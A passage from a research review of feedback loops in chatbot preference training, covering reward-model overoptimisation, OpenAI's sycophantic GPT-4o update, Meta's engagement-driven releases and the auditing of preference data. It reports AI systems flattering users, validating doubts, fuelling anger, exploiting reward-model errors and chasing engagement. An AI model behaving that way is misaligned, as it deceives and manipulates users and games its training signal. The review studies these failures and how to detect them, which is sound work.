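The source of the labels probably matters most. A fixed judge marks down answers that exploit a mistake in the reward model, and the next reward model learns from those labels. This correction can't happen if the latest model's answers are always labelled as better. Wang and colleagues' DPO test fits this explanation. When training continued from the latest model, the right-leaning share went from 63.1% to 61.3% over three rounds, a change small enough to be chance, while the quality score rose from 2.28 to 2.50 out of 3. The same kind of loop had increased the slant when models imitated their own text.

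But a fixed judge corrects only the errors it can detect. Screening for gibberish should not favour either political side, whereas the raters in the earlier example preferred flattery.

Carrying over the weights lets small changes accumulate, good or bad, but isn't enough by itself to make a trait grow. *Idempotent* repeatedly trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on its own documents, without restarts or preferences, and found no significant amplification. Traits grew when the weights carried over and the labels also kept pushing in the same direction.

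The evidence that reusing old comparisons helps is less clear. When Wolf and colleagues pooled old comparisons with new ones, they also increased the amount of data, so their results don't separate the two effects. The DPO experiments didn't test pooling. Old comparisons should help most when a new round contains few answers without the trait. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that a planted bias grew over the early rounds, and that its growth slowed once both answers in most new pairs shared it.

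The two main experiments also measured different things, so their results could both hold in the same training run. Wolf and colleagues measured overall quality as scored by the judge, so a trait that the judge didn't penalize could have grown without affecting their results. The DPO experiment measured traits and coherence, but not whether the answers became more useful. To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to plant a trait in one model and test every combination of label source, starting weights and old data, measuring both the trait and the quality of the answers.

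### What small models and simulated raters leave untested

The policies in the two main preference experiments had 410 million and 4 billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues chose the smaller size partly because earlier work had found that policy size didn't change the general course of overoptimisation, and partly to limit computation. For each repetition of each design, four rounds took about 35 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and scoring the results took another 18.

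The judge in this experiment was also 17 times as large as the policy. With current chatbots, the judge is often the less knowledgeable one, since a model may know more about a medical or legal question than the person who rates its answer. Raters can then prefer a persuasive but mistaken answer round after round. Training a small policy against a large judge doesn't test for this problem, however many rounds it includes.

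A simulated judge applies the same standard in every round, whereas human raters disagree with each other, lose concentration and may come to like the style they see most. None of these experiments let the judge's standard change in response to the model, so they do not test the theory of changing tastes. They also used fixed sets of prompts, but real users choose what to ask, and a model that is good at comforting people may attract more requests for comfort.

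Slow effects would also be easy to miss. In the earlier example of a 52% preference between two writing styles, the favoured style eventually took over, but in four rounds its share would have risen only from 50% to 54%. That rise would count as no amplification under a rule that ignores changes of less than 15 points, and 12 test questions are too few to measure it. Meta's social chatbot has been through far more than four rounds, so a preference too weak to show up in a four-round experiment could still noticeably affect a product.

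## Case reports from deployed chatbots

Experiments with simulated judges can't show what happens when millions of users supply the feedback. Most evidence on that comes from companies describing their own products. OpenAI has explained how an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, and Meta has published results for 15 versions of its social chatbot. One group of outside researchers has searched public chat logs for signs of a feedback loop.

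### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

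OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

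A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a plain one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 60%, it scores 0.2 points higher. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta=0.1$, the trained model gives the flattering answer 2% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

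OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, choices between answers and usage patterns. These measures overlap with the signal it had just added to the training, so the favourable result was weak evidence of quality. Some of the experts who chat with each model before release said this one felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the model anyway because the users had responded well.

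Afterwards, OpenAI promised that problems with behaviour, including deception and personality issues, could block a launch even when user tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an opt-in early trial to users and announce small updates.

This case documents only one update guided by a flawed signal, rather than a loop that grew over many rounds. The thumbs ratings were reactions to ChatGPT's own answers, so the model's outputs did influence its later training, as in a feedback loop. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and nobody knows what further training on reactions to the new version would have done. It might have reinforced the flattery if users enjoyed it, or reduced it if they found it irritating.

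### Sycophancy as a training target

OpenAI then began to train against sycophancy directly. It scored model responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

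That is a large improvement, and the measurement on real conversations is the stronger evidence because nobody selected the prompts. But once developers train a model on a score, that score becomes a weaker test, because the model may have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

GPT-5 introduced another feedback loop. A program called a router decides which model answers each message, and OpenAI continually retrains it on signals that include users' preferences, how often they switch models, and measured correctness. The correctness signal may help keep the router from learning only what people like.

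OpenAI's later reports cover related problems. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80% in an October 2025 update. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's August 2026 safety report, has no section on sycophancy, but it includes tests of emotional reliance that use long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, gave acceptable responses 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't consider the difference significant.

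In similar conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. But when OpenAI tested the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses on this subject, and it was still investigating the discrepancy at launch.

### Eight public releases from Meta

Meta's social chatbot has been through many more documented rounds. The table gives Nie and colleagues' results for the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, each compared with the version then in use. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people used the chatbot during the week-long test, and engagement depth measures how much those who used it engaged with it. The last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old version's.

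| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate on user prompts | Win rate on internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
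| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's headline result is that seven of the eight versions raised engagement, which is true of depth. Six raised both depth and breadth, and only four raised both by more than chance could easily explain. Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, that version's entire gain.

Version 12 is the case that Nie and colleagues attribute to overoptimisation. Its loss of depth was barely statistically significant, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The more striking evidence is the gap between its win rates on internal prompts and on user prompts, which resembled the reward model's training data. A second type of reward model, which compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one, did not reveal the problem that the internal prompts exposed. It also favoured version 12 on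 user prompts, by 66.8%.

The table gives little support to the 65% ceiling on win rates that Meta adopted in response, along with a target of 60%. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% and were among the most successful, and Meta released version 14 after adopting the ceiling. The gap between the two win rates more clearly distinguishes version 12, the one failure, from the rest. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. With only one failure, though, any rule that fits these eight versions could be a coincidence.

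Meta also has a commercial reason to retrain often on recent conversations. In one test, Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. Training on the latest prompts produced 10.6% more engagement depth than training on the earlier ones. The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its latest batch of annotated conversations but only 57.2% in the next batch, from mid-October. On live chats with annotators, its accuracy on the next batch was 50.3%, no better than guessing.

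A change in annotators' tastes probably didn't cause that decline. A reward model trained on all the data up to late December predicted the September choices slightly better than the September model had. If annotators had reversed their standards in those three months, the later data should have made the old choices harder to predict. More likely, the new conversations and answers differed from those the reward model had seen. But the annotators worked under stable guidelines, so the result doesn't show whether users' tastes changed.

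### Habits of style

Meta limits each character to 3% of the sampled conversations so that popular characters don't dominate the training data. It also discards near-duplicates and reserves at least 10% of the sample for opening messages. Such limits matter because a selection rule that seems sensible can skew the data. When the team chose prompts where the model's answers scored low on average, it got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because the reward model gives lower scores in long conversations.

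Meta also tracks stylistic habits such as length, lists, emoji and stock phrases. It compares how often these appear in preferred and rejected answers, then checks whether they become more common after each stage of training. The team removes pairs of answers that differ greatly in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model is less likely to learn to reward those features instead of quality.

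The share of the chatbot's responses with a positive tone still rose, from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. About half of that rise came before the public launch, so public feedback can't explain all of it. A positive tone also isn't the same as sycophancy, and the chatbot got better at following its characters' instructions, breaking them in 5.8% of responses, down from 26.6% in version 2.

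The evidence on emoji is harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp rise in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, followed by a correction. But in their detailed results, 16% and 17% of those versions' responses contain emoji, down from 28% in version 1. They may have measured the two trends on different prompts.

Removing a bias from the reward model isn't always enough. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emoji from the answers before the reward model scored them, so it could no longer reward emoji directly. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers conclude that the model being trained was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

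If so, a habit can pass between versions through the prompts, which contain the chatbot's own earlier replies. Another possible explanation is that answers with emoji are also warmer or more excited, and the reward model scores that wording higher even with the emoji removed. Repeating the experiment with emoji deleted from the earlier messages as well would help separate the two explanations.

Some failures affected only certain users. The chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English. Its reward model was biased towards English answers to Hindi prompts, so more training on the same reward would have preserved the error. Meta collected extra comparisons for this case and added examples of the failure to the training data, which cut wrong-language replies from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

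### What a thumbs-up measures

Meta's researchers also tried to predict users' reactions and found several reasons not to train directly on the predictions. People often don't react to a useful clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor learns to favour long answers over questions. People also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor learns to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues link this to OpenAI's case.

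The subject of the conversation also affects the ratings. If 90% of reactions to romantic role-play are positive but only 60% of reactions to generated images are, a model can predict reactions fairly well from the subject alone. It can also rely too much on how happy the user seemed in earlier messages.

In a small study, predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat largely agreed with the main reward model, and the scores rose from version 7 to version 12, which failed. Agreement between signals therefore offers little reassurance if they all come from the same loop. Meta now uses these predictions only to help rank candidate answers for supervised training, where they have less influence.

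Even a perfect prediction of engagement wouldn't show whether users benefit. People may keep chatting because the chatbot helps them, because they are lonely or because its character begs them not to leave. Depth also counts only people who used the chatbot that week, so a version that drives away casual users can raise the average without anyone using it more. To measure benefit, Meta would have to follow randomly assigned groups for longer and ask whether they were glad they spent the time, or measure outcomes such as loneliness.

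### When a chatbot returns users' own beliefs

A chatbot trained on its users' opinions may also repeat those opinions to them as if they were independent advice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this with $N$ agents, one AI and $N-1$ people, who all estimate the same unknown number. Each person regularly takes a new measurement with random error. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each weight $\lambda_1$, and broadcasts the result. Each person then combines that result with their own measurements, giving the AI's belief weight $\lambda_2$.

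The error is double counting. The AI's belief already contains each person's earlier measurements, but people treat it as new evidence and pass it back to the AI. Each round trip multiplies the weight of the old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Beliefs lock in when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the recycled evidence fades. With both at 0.11 it is 1.21, and the recycled evidence becomes 45 times as heavy after 20 round trips. New measurements accumulate only in proportion to time, so they can never correct the early errors. (The theorem as printed refers to people's private estimates, which always approach the truth. The proof concerns their combined beliefs.)

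The threshold is too easy to meet when there are many users. With 100 million users, weights just above 0.0001 would be enough, so almost any popular chatbot would cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI averages users' opinions, so that $\lambda_1=1/(N-1)$, the number of users cancels out and the condition becomes $\lambda_2>1$. Lock-in then requires people to treat the AI's belief as more certain than the AI does.

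The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the final belief is. With 100 people and weights of 0.11, the model's equations imply a permanent error well under a tenth of the typical error in one measurement, because the AI pools many independent measurements before beliefs stop changing. Lock-in is more dangerous if everyone starts with the same misconception, since pooling doesn't remove a shared error.

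Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on topics from an online debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that could see the group's opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale, although the copies received no new evidence. But the prompts encouraged this. Qiu and colleagues instructed the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, and told the other copies that the authority had expertise and that they must take an unambiguous stance.

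### Chat logs before and after new versions

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They focused on the 2.5% that concerned morality, politics or religion.

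Their main measure takes random pairs of concepts $u$ and $v$ from users' messages and finds the smallest branch, $T_{uv}$, that contains both. If $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree, diversity is

$$D=1-\frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

In a tree of a million concepts, $D$ is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of a thousand concepts. The measure is very sensitive to repetition. If 99% of pairs are unrelated and 1% are identical, $D$ falls from 1 to 0.33. A small rise in how many people raise the same subject could therefore look like a large loss of diversity.

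The researchers tested whether the trend in diversity turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, it turned downwards significantly at all three switches they could study. The results were weaker for the last GPT-3.5 switch, with no significant fall on four of the six measures. Over the longer term, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

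The same pattern could appear if a new version attracted more programmers or students, whose messages cover a narrower range. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each person's identity, language and other characteristics. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but the fall was significant on only two and narrowly missed significance on the main measure (p = 0.07). A change of users is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, though people may also have started using the new version for different tasks.

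Outside events might also explain the falls. There were only three switches, and two of the versions have the same date in their names, so a news story or the start of a university term might have affected both. The researchers treat their results as early evidence and say they don't know what caused the falls.

Even if new versions caused the falls, a feedback loop may not have been involved. A version that had learned nothing from users could also narrow the conversation, for example by answering more briefly or suggesting fewer ideas for people to take up. Qiu and colleagues didn't observe what OpenAI used to train each version. They also didn't measure beliefs, and someone who raises fewer political subjects with a chatbot may hold the same opinions as before.

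A company could test for a feedback loop by training two new versions from the same model, one with recent user data and one without, and randomly assigning users to them. If only the version trained on recent user data narrowed the range of topics people wrote about, and the gap between the two groups widened after further rounds of training, that would be strong evidence of a loop.

### Auditing preference data

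OpenAI's experts and Meta's internal prompts both revealed warning signs that didn't show up in signals from users. This suggests that before the next round of training, an auditor should compare training scores with measures from outside the loop, such as expert judgement, factual checks and users' satisfaction months later. If the training score keeps rising while an outside measure stalls or falls, the developer should stop and find out why. Once an outside measure becomes a reward, as OpenAI's sycophancy score did, the auditor needs another that the developer hasn't trained on.

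Meta keeps its test conversations separate from its training data and regularly replaces them, which keeps them relevant to what users ask. But if the prompts and the model change together, an auditor can't tell which caused a change in the results. Reusing a fixed set of prompts for every version solves that problem and can reveal slow drift. Developers need both fixed and regularly replaced prompts, since a fixed set will gradually stop resembling real conversations.

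The audit also needs raters who didn't supply the training labels, since new labels from the same people would repeat their biases. People who rarely use the chatbot are a good choice, because their judgements can also reveal whether regular users' tastes have shifted.

Using several raters per pair helps with a different problem, random disagreement. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model against one randomly chosen rater, training seemed to raise its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where three raters agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. But three raters can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement doesn't replace an independent group.

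One source of shared bias might be the work itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters in this state, and it raises their chance of preferring such an answer by $\delta$, the overall preference changes from $p_0$ to

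$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, that is a score advantage of 0.12. Training with $\beta=0.1$ would raise the share of such answers from 50% to 77%. As with raters who prefer flattery, collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias.

These figures are illustrative, and the mechanism is still a hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate violent or abusive content, not from those who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether preferences change during a shift or after distressing prompts, which requires timestamps and a code for each rater. A developer could also randomly assign the same pairs of answers to raters at the start or end of a shift. To measure the difference to within two percentage points,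 the developer would need nearly 5,000 judgements from each end of the shift.

Their proposed pilot study would test only whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, by comparing three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts. It couldn't show whether stressed raters caused any difference between the stages, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of them. A judging model's tendencies can carry over into the model being trained, and an audit of human raters wouldn't detect them. To detect them, people would have to judge a random sample of the pairs again without seeing the judging model's choices.
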